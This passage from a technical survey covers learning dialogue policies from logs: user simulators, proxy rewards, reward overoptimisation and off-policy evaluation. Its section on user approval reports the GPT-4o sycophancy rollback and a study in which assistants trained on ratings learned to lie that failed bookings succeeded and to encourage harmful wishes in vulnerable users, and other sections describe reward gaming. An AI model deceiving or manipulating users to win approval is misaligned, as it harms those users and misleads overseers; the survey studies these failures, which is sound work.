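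Two versions of CollabLLM learned from a fixed set of conversations generated in advance. One copied the best replies, and the other applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of better and worse replies. Two further versions continued training in new simulated conversations. On 200 maths problems, preference training on the fixed set reached 15.5% accuracy, and further training in new conversations reached 16.5%. The original model, instructed to ask questions, scored 12.5%. These differences are close to the sampling error for 200 problems.

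Wu and colleagues also tested their assistant, CollabLLM, with 201 people, who wrote documents using either it or a comparison assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and its users spent 10.4% less time. A simulator can therefore be useful without copying people accurately, perhaps because asking about unclear requests helps with many kinds of user.

Wang and colleagues compared training from fixed contexts with training in full simulated conversations. A fixed context shows the assistant a history that another system produced, so the assistant never has to recover from its own errors. The researchers trained one model, Gemma-3-4B, in three ways:

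- with GRPO on fixed histories
- in conversations with a prompted 7-billion-parameter model as the user
- in conversations with the same user model after "calibration", which meant fine-tuning it on examples of user behaviour

They then measured accuracy on maths problems and, for document editing, the overlap between the final text and a reference version (the BLEU score).

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Maths accuracy |
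|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| Fixed contexts | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

The margins are standard deviations over three runs. Wang and colleagues say that interactive training consistently beats fixed contexts, but with the uncalibrated simulator it lowered the editing score by 7.7 points, possibly because the simulated user could see the reference document. If it revealed parts of the text, the assistant could have learned to wait for them. Calibrating the simulator removed this loss, but the resulting lead over fixed contexts in editing is within the variation between runs.

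The paper describes fine-tuning on real human turns, but in the experiments a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, generated the user turns. The same model simulated the user in the final test and judged the maths answers. Calibration therefore taught the training simulator to imitate the test user. Because no people took part, the experiment doesn't show that calibration brings a simulator closer to people.

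Suh and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question because they changed only the simulator and then tested the assistants on people. Participants preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons (± 4.2 points), which is no detectable gain. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator fine-tuned on WildChat to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained with role-play in 57.3% (both ± 3.8 points).

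An automated test, WildBench, allowed more comparisons. Each assistant wrote the next reply in 1,024 held-out conversations, and language models checked each reply against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play from the first message | 55.4% |
| Real first message, then role-play | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a description of the user's manner | 61.3% |
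| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% |

A larger fine-tuned simulator, with 32 billion parameters, raised the last figure to 75.0%, while larger role-playing models gave no clear gain. The fine-tuned simulator helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding. WildBench's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data, which may partly explain why the gain was larger there than with the study's participants.

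The failure of role-play here seems to conflict with CollabLLM's success with people. The studies differ in their tasks, their rewards and the model that played the user, so either result may depend on its setting. For instance, CollabLLM's reward explicitly favoured interactivity, and its users all had the same kind of task.

Phan and colleagues' simulator, MIMESIS, goes further in imitating people. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, then on examples in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits at suitable moments. These habits include withholding a requirement, changing the goal and refusing to clarify.

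The researchers froze this simulator and trained an agent against it with GRPO. They tested the agent in eight task environments with nine user models not used in its training. It averaged 29.5, against 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and scored higher than that agent with all nine user models. Turning the simulator's private "thoughts" into coaching notes for the agent raised the average to 31.1.

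Phan and colleagues tested these agents with nine user models but not with people. Nine models are a broader test than one, and in Suh and colleagues' experiments, switching simulators exposed the same weakness as the study with people. But some of the nine belong to the same family of commercial models that had made the customer-service tasks about 20 points too easy, so success with all nine could still overstate success with people.

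None of these four groups describes a reward that penalises the simulator's uncertainty. They relied on making the simulator more realistic or keeping the simulated continuation short. Greater realism reduces the average error, but optimisation can still exploit the errors that remain. Developers could combine realism with an uncertainty penalty by fine-tuning several simulators on different groups of logged users and lowering the reward wherever their predicted success rates disagree.

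### Simulators with a chosen type of user

Developers often want to train a system on a particular kind of user, such as one who is easily frustrated. A common method is to have a language model read each logged conversation to the end and label the user. The simulator then learns to write the user's messages from the label and the conversation so far. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) shows that this builds the old system's behaviour into the simulated user. For example, a customer may have been labelled "frustrated" because the old system was unhelpful. Given that label, the simulator will produce angry messages even if the new system is helpful.

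In one example, customers buy product A 80% of the time when the system recommends it, and product B 20% of the time. The old system recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labelled "bought". If the simulator draws labels at that rate and follows them, half of its customers buy regardless of which product the system recommends. A new policy that always recommends product A would succeed with 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones. Training on the simulated customers would therefore not favour either product.

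One proposed remedy is to restrict labels to facts settled before the conversation began. Another is to have the simulator predict the user's mood and intention at each turn, using only what has happened so far. A third is to give the simulator a description of the system it is talking to.

The simulators used to test the second and third remedies were trained on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants, then paired with four held-out assistants. One of these four assistants was extremely brief. People wrote 11.7 words per turn to it and showed negative sentiment in 11.9% of cases. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per turn and showed negative sentiment in 26.8% of cases. With both remedies, the simulator's figures were 11.8 words and 12.2%.

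The match was less close on WildChat. People wrote highly detailed requests 11.5% of the time, while the simulator that updated its state at each turn did so 21.1% of the time. An unlabelled simulator was closer, at 11.3%, but its conversations were too short. Tennenholtz and colleagues compared all these simulators with human data but did not train a policy against any of them, so how the remedies would affect a learned policy is unknown.

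Suh and colleagues' simulator may also have a milder form of this problem. Its summary of what the person wanted came from the logged conversation, and some people may have decided part of what they wanted only after reading the old assistant's answers.

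## Task completion and other proxy rewards

All the methods so far are designed to maximise reward, which helps users only if the reward measures what they came for. Suppose a customer contacts an internet provider to get a dropping connection fixed. The log records that the bot closed the ticket, and the learner receives a reward of 1. This is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. It can be wrong even when the log contains plenty of data.

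### Four definitions of completion

Suppose a caller wants a table for four at 7 pm in an Italian restaurant in the centre, and also wants its phone number. The system finds a suitable restaurant and gives the number, but it mishears the time and books for 7.30. The caller doesn't notice and hangs up.

| Definition of completion | This call | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match to an assigned task | Failure | A task set in advance |
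| Partial credit | 4 details out of 5 | A task set in advance |
| The user's own report | Success | An answer from the user |
| Call ended or ticket closed | Success | Only the log |

NJFun's reward used exact matching, which detects the wrong time but gives the call the same score as one in which the system understood nothing. Partial credit gives the two calls different scores, so the learner gets more information. If all details count equally, though, a wrong phone number lowers the reward as much as a wrong day.

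Real customers have no assigned task, so developers often have to ask them whether they got what they wanted. Customers can answer only from what they know at the time, and this caller won't discover the mistake until they get to the restaurant. The COMMUNICATOR reward gave separate points for recorded completion and for the caller's belief that the task was complete, since the two can differ. The end of a call is the easiest measure to record but the weakest, because callers hang up whether they have what they need or have given up.

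### Fitting a reward to user satisfaction

Task completion also leaves out much of what users care about. NJFun's learned policy completed more tasks than choosing actions at random did, but callers' ratings did not change significantly. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed using such ratings to determine how much each aspect of a conversation should count.

Their method starts with a list of the details that the user and the system must exchange. For a train enquiry, these are the departure city, the destination, the part of the day and the departure time. The evaluator compares the details exchanged in each dialogue with those in the assigned task, and computes

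$$\kappa=\frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the proportion of details that match, and $P(E)$ is the proportion that would match by chance. In the paper's illustration, one system gets 79.5% of details right and chance would give 7.9%, so $\kappa$ is 0.777. Correcting for chance allows comparisons between tasks of different difficulty, since guessing one of four cities is easier than guessing one of a hundred.

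The evaluator also measures costs $c_i$, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict users' satisfaction ratings from

$$\text{performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(c_i)$$

where $\mathcal N$ converts each measure to standard deviations from its mean. With ratings from 16 invented users, the result is $0.40\,\mathcal N(\kappa)-0.78\,\mathcal N(\text{repairs})$. The first of two systems has the higher average $\kappa$, 0.83 against 0.66, but it needs 27 repair utterances per dialogue and the second needs only 10. The formula therefore favours the second system.

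Once developers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without further surveys, which makes the formula an attractive reward. But the regression was fitted to dialogues from existing systems, and a learner can find policies that produce different ones. In the example, 12 fewer repair utterances raise the predicted performance as much as an increase of 0.66 in $\kappa$. A system that never checked for misunderstandings would have no repairs, so it could get many more details wrong and still score well. If no user has tried such a system, the ratings can't show whether users would accept it.

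Walker and colleagues warn against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks without testing it there. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that in such tests, predictions were much better for the TOOT system than for ANNIE. The framework also could not distinguish between groups of users. In addition, $\kappa$ treats all correct answers alike, so a system that suggests a slow local train scores as well as one that finds the express.

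### Corpus success on MultiWOZ

Many researchers avoid the cost of surveys by computing success from recorded conversations. The usual source is MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations in which one crowd worker played a tourist with a written goal and another played a clerk at an information centre. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) examined 13 systems evaluated on this collection. Only two of the original papers reported tests in which people held full conversations with the system.

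To compute corpus success, a script gives the system each recorded conversation up to every turn and collects its reply. The replies contain placeholders such as "[hotel name]" instead of actual values. When a reply contains a name placeholder, the script searches the database for places that meet the user's requirements so far. The conversation counts as a success if, for each type of service, the last place offered fits the user's goal and the replies mention every detail the user was meant to ask for.

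The user's turns come from the recording, so they answer the clerk and not the system under test. Suppose the clerk asked a tourist how many nights they wanted to stay, and the tourist answered "Three". If the system instead gives a hotel's name, address, postcode and phone number at that point, the next user turn is still "Three", which makes no sense as a reply. Researchers call this a *context mismatch*. The script still credits the system with the name and all three details, so a system can score well by mentioning many details at suitable moments, even if it could not sustain a conversation.

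Nekvinda and Dušek found that researchers also computed corpus success in different ways. Some scripts accepted an offer if any of the matching places fitted the goal, some required all of them to fit, and some picked one at random. The system DAMD had a published success rate of 60.4%, but scored 47.6% under Nekvinda and Dušek's standard script and 63.0% under a more lenient version. UniConv had a higher published rate than HDSA (76.3% against 68.9%), but a much lower one under the standard script (58.7% against 79.4%).

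A shared script solves this problem but not the mismatch. Even under the standard script, LAVA, a system trained with corpus success as its reward, succeeded in 93.5% of conversations, while the human clerks whose replies it had learned from succeeded in 90.9%. LAVA and the two other systems trained by reinforcement learning also had the most repetitive wording. They used between 315 and 1,218 different three-word sequences, while the other ten systems each used at least 1,755 and the clerks used 25,212.

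For *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues paid users to hold 400 conversations with each of four systems and say whether they had achieved their goal. One of the systems was a second version of LAVA that learned from the outcomes of the logged conversations instead of from corpus success.

| System | Corpus success | Success reported by users |
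|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 90.8% |
| LAVA, trained on corpus success | 94.8% | 63.3% |
| LAVA, trained on logged outcomes | 73.4% | 63.0% |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 55.3% |

Lubis and colleagues report a correlation of −0.46 between the two measures across four systems. The correlation is negative only because of AuGPT, which builds on a large pretrained language model. Among the other three systems it is +0.48, so four systems are too few to show that corpus success is generally misleading.

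The comparison between the two versions of LAVA is better evidence than the fall from 94.8% to 63.3%. Training one version on corpus success gave it a 21-point lead on that measure, but users found both about equally successful. With real users, LAVA had to rely on a separate program to track their requirements, and that program was fully correct only about half the time. Its errors may have contributed to the fall, but both versions used the same program, so it can't explain why the lead disappeared.

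### Learning a reward from pairs of conversations

Corpus success gives one mark for a whole conversation, with no indication of which turns earned it. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, developed a method called CASPI that learns a reward for each turn. They trained ten small models by imitation on different parts of MultiWOZ and collected their replies throughout training, so the collection contained both poor attempts and good ones. Each attempt $\tau$ received the score

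$$M(\tau)=\text{Inform}+\text{Success}+\lambda\cdot\text{BLEU}$$

Inform measures whether the places offered fit the user's goal, and BLEU measures overlap with the clerk's wording. One variant of Success gives partial credit for the share of requested details provided.

A neural network then assigns a reward to every turn. If $R(\tau)$ is the total for a conversation, training adjusts the network so that for each pair of attempts

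$$\frac{R(\tau_1)}{R(\tau_1)+R(\tau_2)}\approx\frac{M(\tau_1)}{M(\tau_1)+M(\tau_2)}$$

In one short conversation, the turn that booked a train received a reward of 0.23, and the goodbye received 0.02. The final system imitates the logged turns but gives more weight to those with a high reward from that turn onward.

If the two sides of the equation matched exactly for every pair, $R(\tau)$ would be proportional to $M(\tau)$. The comparisons therefore help divide the score among turns, but they add no information about what users want. With CASPI, corpus success for a system called MinTL rose from 74.9% to 85.6%, a gain on the measure that CASPI had learned to reproduce. The claim that CASPI needs less data also relies on corpus measures. According to *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue* (2022), the version published a year later, training on 20% of the data gave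 results comparable to the best earlier system on two of three measures.

Ramachandran and colleagues noticed two problems, especially in systems trained on little data. "Greedy" systems booked a service too early, for example ordering a taxi before asking where the user wanted to go. "Cautious" systems gave long replies full of details nobody had asked for, which avoided losing reward for leaving one out. The small datasets may have contributed, but the score does little to discourage either behaviour.

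The researchers then had a person compare pairs of replies from 40 dialogues and used these judgements alongside the automatic score. Three raters found the resulting system's replies more appropriate and more fluent in a test of 24 dialogues, which is too small to be more than weak evidence. The experiment does show how developers can keep the learning method and change only who judges the comparisons.

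### Too little data or the wrong target

In the internet provider example, the bot earns a reward of 1 for every closed ticket. After suggesting a fix, it can send one of three messages. It can ask whether the fix worked, offer a call from a technician, or discourage further questions by warning customers that writing again will send them to the back of the queue. The numbers below are invented, and the lower bound is Hoeffding's, with a 5% chance of error for each message.

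| Message | Logged tickets | Closed in the log | Lower bound | True closure rate | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether it worked | 10,000 | 70% | 69% | 70% | 65% |
| Offer a call | 5 | 100% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Discourage questions | 10,000 | 90% | 89% | 90% | 45% |

The difference between the bot's estimate and what customers get has two parts:

$$\text{logged closure}-\text{solved}=(\text{logged closure}-\text{true closure})+(\text{true closure}-\text{solved})$$

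For the offer of a call, the 40-point gap is all in the first bracket and comes from having only five examples. For the discouraging message, the 45-point gap is all in the second bracket, because the log measures closure accurately but closing a ticket is different from solving the problem.

A learner with no penalty offers a call, because all five logged tickets with that offer closed. A pessimistic learner penalises the call for having so little data and chooses the discouraging message instead. It predicts the closure rate accurately, since about 90% of tickets do close, but it solves only 45% of customers' problems, while the learner with no penalty would have solved 60%. Pessimism corrects the estimation error but leaves customers worse off. More data would have the same effect. With 10,000 logged offers of a call, even a learner with no penalty would estimate the call's closure rate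 at about 60%, its true value, and choose the discouraging message.

The other safeguards do not help either. The discouraging message makes up about half of the log, so a behaviour constraint permits it. The members of an ensemble trained on this log would all predict that the message closes about 90% of tickets, and a good user simulator would predict the same. If the message were rare, a constraint would limit its use, but only because it was rare. Jaques and colleagues' chatbots had a similar fault when their reward led them to ask endless questions.

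Developers who are unsure whether closure is the right target could list several possible targets, score each message on all of them and choose the message whose lowest score is highest. In this example, they would choose the message asking whether the fix worked, whose lowest score is 65%, compared with 60% for a call and 45% for the discouraging message. But this method requires data on whether problems were solved, which cannot be calculated from closed tickets.

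### User approval as a reward

Chat services often invite users to rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost little to collect, and they come from the people the system is supposed to help. But users can approve of a reply that is bad for them, or that they would dislike if they knew more.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check.

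OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use. A model that flatters people may well do better on all of these, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery.

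This account is the company's own early assessment, and several changes happened at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied approval under controlled conditions. In each round, their assistant talked to users simulated by language models, received positive or negative ratings, and trained on them. Each round produced new conversations, so this was not offline learning, but the reward was the same kind that a log of ratings would provide.

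In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. The ratings accurately recorded how users felt at the time, so collecting more of them would only have given stronger evidence that lying led to higher ratings.

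Another setting imitated conversations with a therapist. Some simulated users approved when the assistant encouraged harmful wishes, such as a wish to use drugs. When only 2% of users responded this way, the assistant learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers had written signs of gullibility or dependence into these users' descriptions, so real users might be harder to identify. They acknowledge that much of the simulated feedback is unrealistic for most people, but think it plausible for a minority.

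Two remedies had limited success. Mixing standard safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved results on safety tests. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the assistant then sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

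Developers can use chat logs from deployed systems to train an assistant without using approval as the reward. Suh and colleagues, for example, trained an assistant against their WildChat simulator, with language models providing the scores. This removes the incentive to please a particular user, but the scores are still a proxy, and an assistant can learn to tailor its responses to the models that give them.

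### Pessimism about a learned reward

Many developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a reply. Such a model can be wrong because it has seen too few replies of a certain kind, because the people who rated the replies preferred something other than what the developers want, or both.

Dialogue systems often use reward models to choose among replies. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes $N$ replies and the system sends the one with the highest predicted reward. Increasing $N$ produces more good replies but also more replies that the reward model overrates. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this form of overoptimisation, in which true quality rises at first as $N$ grows, then falls. In the same year, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce the problem, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they don't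 eliminate it. For example, if the raters tended to prefer long replies, every model in the ensemble will learn to overrate length.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a penalty that needs only one reward model. They train a second, usually smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. The prediction should be accurate for replies like those in training and poor for unusual ones. The system chooses the reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the highest

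$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P_\theta(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $T$ gives the reward model's features, $P_\theta$ gives the second network's prediction of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A technique called *curiosity* uses the same kind of prediction error as a bonus, to encourage a learner to try new things. Yu and colleagues use it as a penalty instead, so they call their version *caution*.

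They tested it with a small language model on three sets of reasoning problems, using up to 512 replies per problem. The second network learned only from replies to school-level maths problems like those in the first set (GSM8K). The other two sets contained harder maths (MATH-500) and mostly non-mathematical reasoning (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of $N$, then at $N=512$.

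| Choice based on | School maths | Harder maths | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Predicted reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from choosing among many replies. Yu and colleagues say that school maths accuracy kept improving as $N$ grew, but in these averages it still fell 1.5 points from its peak.

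On the two harder sets, the best method ignored the predicted reward and chose the most typical reply. The reward model was evidently making the choice worse, and the penalty only partly offset this. Yu and colleagues could see this because every problem had a known answer. Developers would find it hard to tell when to stop trusting the reward model in a dialogue with no reliable record of the outcome.

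The penalty is also only a rough measure of uncertainty. A larger second network predicted the features more accurately but led to worse choices, probably because it also predicted the features of unusual replies well. When the second network predicted the features of a random network instead, the penalty was much less useful.

These experiments involved single answers, with no user and no later turns. If the same method were used for the internet provider's bot, the second network would be trained on logs that contain the discouraging message thousands of times. It would probably predict the message's features well, so the penalty would be small. The penalty helps with replies that the reward model overrates because they are unlike its training data, but this message is common in the logs and the reward for it is wrong.

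### Improving the target

Developers can try to correct a proxy by adding other measures to it, such as a penalty $w$ for every ticket that a customer later reopens. Suppose customers reopen 5% of all tickets after the bot asks whether the fix worked, and 8% after the discouraging message. The rewards are then $0.70-0.05w$ and $0.90-0.08w$, so asking earns the higher reward only if $w$ is above about 6.7. The penalty has to be this large because most discouraged customers never come back, even if their problem remains. A penalty that large could also cause other problems, such as leading the bot to keep difficult tickets open so that nobody can reopen them.

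Composite rewards are useful when each part measures something the others miss, but the result depends on how the parts are weighted. PARADISE derives the weights from satisfaction ratings, and those weights may not apply to a new policy. OpenAI's experience suggests that adding a useful signal can do harm if it weakens a more important one.

A limit on a secondary outcome avoids setting a price for it. The learner solves

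$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[c]\le d$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the outcome to be kept low and $d$ is the highest acceptable average. A limit of 6% on reopened tickets would rule out always sending the discouraging message, while still allowing the bot to ask. Developers usually find it easier to say what rate they would accept than to work out a weight of 6.7.

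The learner also has to estimate whether a policy meets the limit, and pessimism helps here. If customers reopened 8 of 200 tickets, the observed rate is 4%, but the Hoeffding upper bound is about 13%. If they reopened 400 of 10,000, the observed rate is the same but the upper bound is 5.2%, and developers can be fairly confident that the policy meets the limit.

An average can hide harm to a small group. An assistant that gave harmful advice only to the 2% of users who welcomed it would satisfy a 5% limit on harmful replies. Developers can set separate limits for different groups, but only if they know which groups to look for.

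The most direct remedy is to check what happened to the user later. After withdrawing the update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users asked later have had time to discover a false booking or regret an impulsive decision. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and may miss harm that users never notice.

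A small number of such checks can be more useful than a large log of the wrong outcome. Suppose the internet provider contacts 100 recipients of each of the two common messages one week later and learns whether their problem is solved. The expected share of solved problems is 65% after the question and 45% after the discouraging message, a difference of 20 points with a standard error of about 7. With so few cases, estimation error matters again, and pessimism is useful. The lower bounds are 53% and 33%, so a cautious learner correctly chooses the question.

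This works only if the customers who reply are representative. Suppose that 80% of customers with a solved problem answer the survey, whichever message the bot sent. Of those whose problem remains, suppose 40% answer if the bot asked whether the fix worked, but only 10% answer if it discouraged further questions. Among customers who answer, 79% of those who got the question and 87% of those who got the discouraging message then report a solved problem, so the discouraging message again scores higher.

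Where possible, developers should therefore check outcomes that don't depend on the user's reply. An internet provider can test whether the connection has stayed up. In the booking experiment, the tool's error message showed that the booking had failed, so a reward based on that message would have given the assistant nothing for claiming success.

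## Estimating a policy's value before deployment

Before deploying a new policy, developers need to know how much reward it would earn with real users. The learning method already estimates this, but maximisation bias has probably inflated the estimate, because the method chose the policy whose estimate was highest. NJFun's model, for example, predicted about twice the reward that the system earned with new callers. Running the policy in the same model again would repeat the same errors. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates a policy's value from conversations that another policy produced.

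### Reusing logged outcomes

Suppose a system chose at random between two actions at ten points in every logged dialogue. Some dialogues will contain all ten choices that the new policy would have made. Their average reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value if developers fixed the policy before looking at the outcomes. But only about one dialogue in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ matches, so a log of 5,000 contains about five, which is far too few to compare candidates. If 100 policies each succeed 60% of the time and each has five matching dialogues, about eight of them will succeed in all five.

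The plain average also goes wrong when some dialogues contain more choices than others. Suppose that under the new policy half of all dialogues would have two choices and a 90% success rate, and the other half would have ten choices and a 50% success rate. A short dialogue in the log matches the policy one time in four, and a long one only one time in 1,024, so nearly all the matches are short. Their average success rate is about 90%, while the policy's true rate is 70%.

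*Importance sampling* corrects this by giving more weight to dialogues that the old policy was less likely to produce than the new one:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$R_i$ is the total reward of dialogue $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The users' reply probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so developers don't need a model of the users. In the example, the weight is 4 for a matching short dialogue, 1,024 for a matching long one and zero for all the others.

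The estimate is unbiased but has very high variance. With 1,000 logged dialogues of ten choices each, two successful dialogues that match the new policy's choices would give an estimated success rate of 205%. If the new policy succeeds 70% of the time, the variance of one weighted outcome is $1{,}024\times0.7-0.7^2\approx716$. Reducing the standard error to five percentage points would then take about 290,000 logged dialogues, compared with 84 dialogues if the new policy were run directly.

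*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% and reduces the number of dialogues needed to about 86,000, but it biases the estimate when the log is small. With a single dialogue, the weight cancels and the estimate is that dialogue's reward. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, point out that small logs therefore pull the estimate towards the old policy's value. Another variant weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, but this does not help when the only reward comes at the end of the dialogue.

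The weights are much smaller if the old policy usually made the choices that the new one would make. If it did so 90% of the time at each of the ten decision points, about 35% of dialogues match the new policy throughout, and each has a weight of 2.9. About 610 dialogues then give a standard error of five percentage points. Keeping a policy close to the logged behaviour therefore also makes it easier to test.

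Reweighting fails if the behaviour policy is deterministic. Suppose the behaviour policy always confirms the date and the new policy never does. Every logged dialogue that reaches this decision has a weight of zero, because the new policy would not take the logged action, and no logged dialogue contains the action the new policy would take. If all dialogues reach this decision, importance sampling estimates the new policy's value as zero, and weighted importance sampling divides zero by zero.

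### Estimating values and correcting them

*Fitted Q evaluation* learns the Q-values of one fixed policy. It repeatedly trains a function to match

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

for every logged transition. The sum averages over the actions that the new policy would take next, so the update contains no maximum to inflate the values. The policy's estimated value is its average Q-value in the opening states.

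This method doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities. It can also combine parts of different dialogues, because a dialogue that matches the new policy's choice at one turn is evidence about that turn, whatever happened at the others. If the logged choices were random and the state recurs, about 2,500 of 5,000 dialogues are informative about each of the ten choices, although only five match the new policy on all ten. However, extrapolation error can make the method's value estimates for unlogged actions badly wrong. A value function trained on the same log as the policy is likely to overestimate the same actions as the learner did.

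*Doubly robust* estimation starts with the estimated values and uses the logged outcomes to correct them. For dialogues with one choice, the estimate is the average over the log of

$$\hat V(s)+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the new policy's average Q-value in state $s$. Suppose the Q-function predicts that an open question succeeds 80% of the time. In 1,000 logged calls, the old system asked it at random half of the time, and it succeeded in 65% of those calls. The average error on these 500 calls is −15 points. Each has a weight of 2 and they make up half of the log, so the correction is −15 points and the estimate is 65%.

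For longer dialogues, developers apply the same correction at every turn, working backwards from the end. The estimate is right on average if either the action probabilities or the Q-values are correct, provided the Q-values come from separate data. Good Q-values also reduce the variance, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors, which are then small. But after ten random choices a weight can still be 1,024, so a few dialogues may dominate the correction.

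| Method | What it needs from the log | Result if the old system never took the new policy's action |
|---|---|---|
| Matching dialogues | Random choices and enough matches | No estimate |
| Importance sampling | The probability of every logged action | Zero or undefined |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Examples of the new policy's actions in similar states | A guess |
| Doubly robust | Both the probabilities and the examples | The same guess, uncorrected |

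No method in the table detects confounding. In the earlier example of human agents and bad telephone lines, a policy that never confirms succeeds 67.5% of the time, but all four methods estimate 78% because the action probabilities and the Q-values leave out line quality. If line quality were recorded, an unconfirmed call would have a weight of 1.25 on a good line and 5 on a bad one, and importance sampling would give the correct 67.5%.

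### An interval from transition counts

A single estimate doesn't show how far it might be from the truth. Tetreault and colleagues calculated an interval for the policies learned from their 100 tutoring dialogues, in four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts and find the best policy for them.
2. For every state and action, draw a new set of transition probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over sets of probabilities, with the counts as its parameters.
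3. Compute the value of the same policy under the drawn probabilities.
4. Repeat the draw 1,000 times, then discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values.

With counts of 3, 2 and 5, the first probability lies between 0.07 and 0.60 in 95% of draws. With counts of 300, 200 and 500, it lies between 0.27 and 0.33. Step 3 turns this uncertainty about single transitions into uncertainty about the value of the whole policy.

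Tetreault and colleagues compared five models with different states:

| What the state records | Predicted value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the last answer was correct | 6.15 | 0.21 to 23.73 |
| Correctness and the student's certainty | 31.92 | −5.31 to 60.48 |
| These two and frustration | 32.99 | −4.12 to 61.30 |
| These two and the share of correct answers so far | 28.50 | −5.89 to 57.82 |
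| These two and whether the concept is a repeat | 42.56 | 28.37 to 59.29 |

Half of the dialogues earned +100 and half −100, so the tutor's existing policy averaged zero. Adding the student's certainty to the state raises the predicted value from 6.15 to 31.92, but the interval now includes zero, so the new policy might be no better than the existing one. Adding repeated concepts raises the value again and narrows the interval, even though it divides the same dialogues among more states. The researchers had not yet explained this, but they had found that a few poorly estimated transitions can keep an interval wide.

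One model counted as better than another only if its lower bound was above the other's upper bound. Only the pair of models in the first and last rows met this test, once the data included 13 students. A system could use the same rule to switch from a simple model to a richer one as its log grows.

The intervals have two limits. The first is that the draws centre on the same counts the learner used to select the policy. Suppose a learner picks a rare action because it succeeded in four of five tries, but its true success rate is 60%. The draws average 80%, with an interval from 40% to 99%. The interval is suitably wide, but its centre is 20 points too high, and drawing more models won't correct that. Tetreault and colleagues also chose the best of five state designs on the same data, which adds another round of selection.

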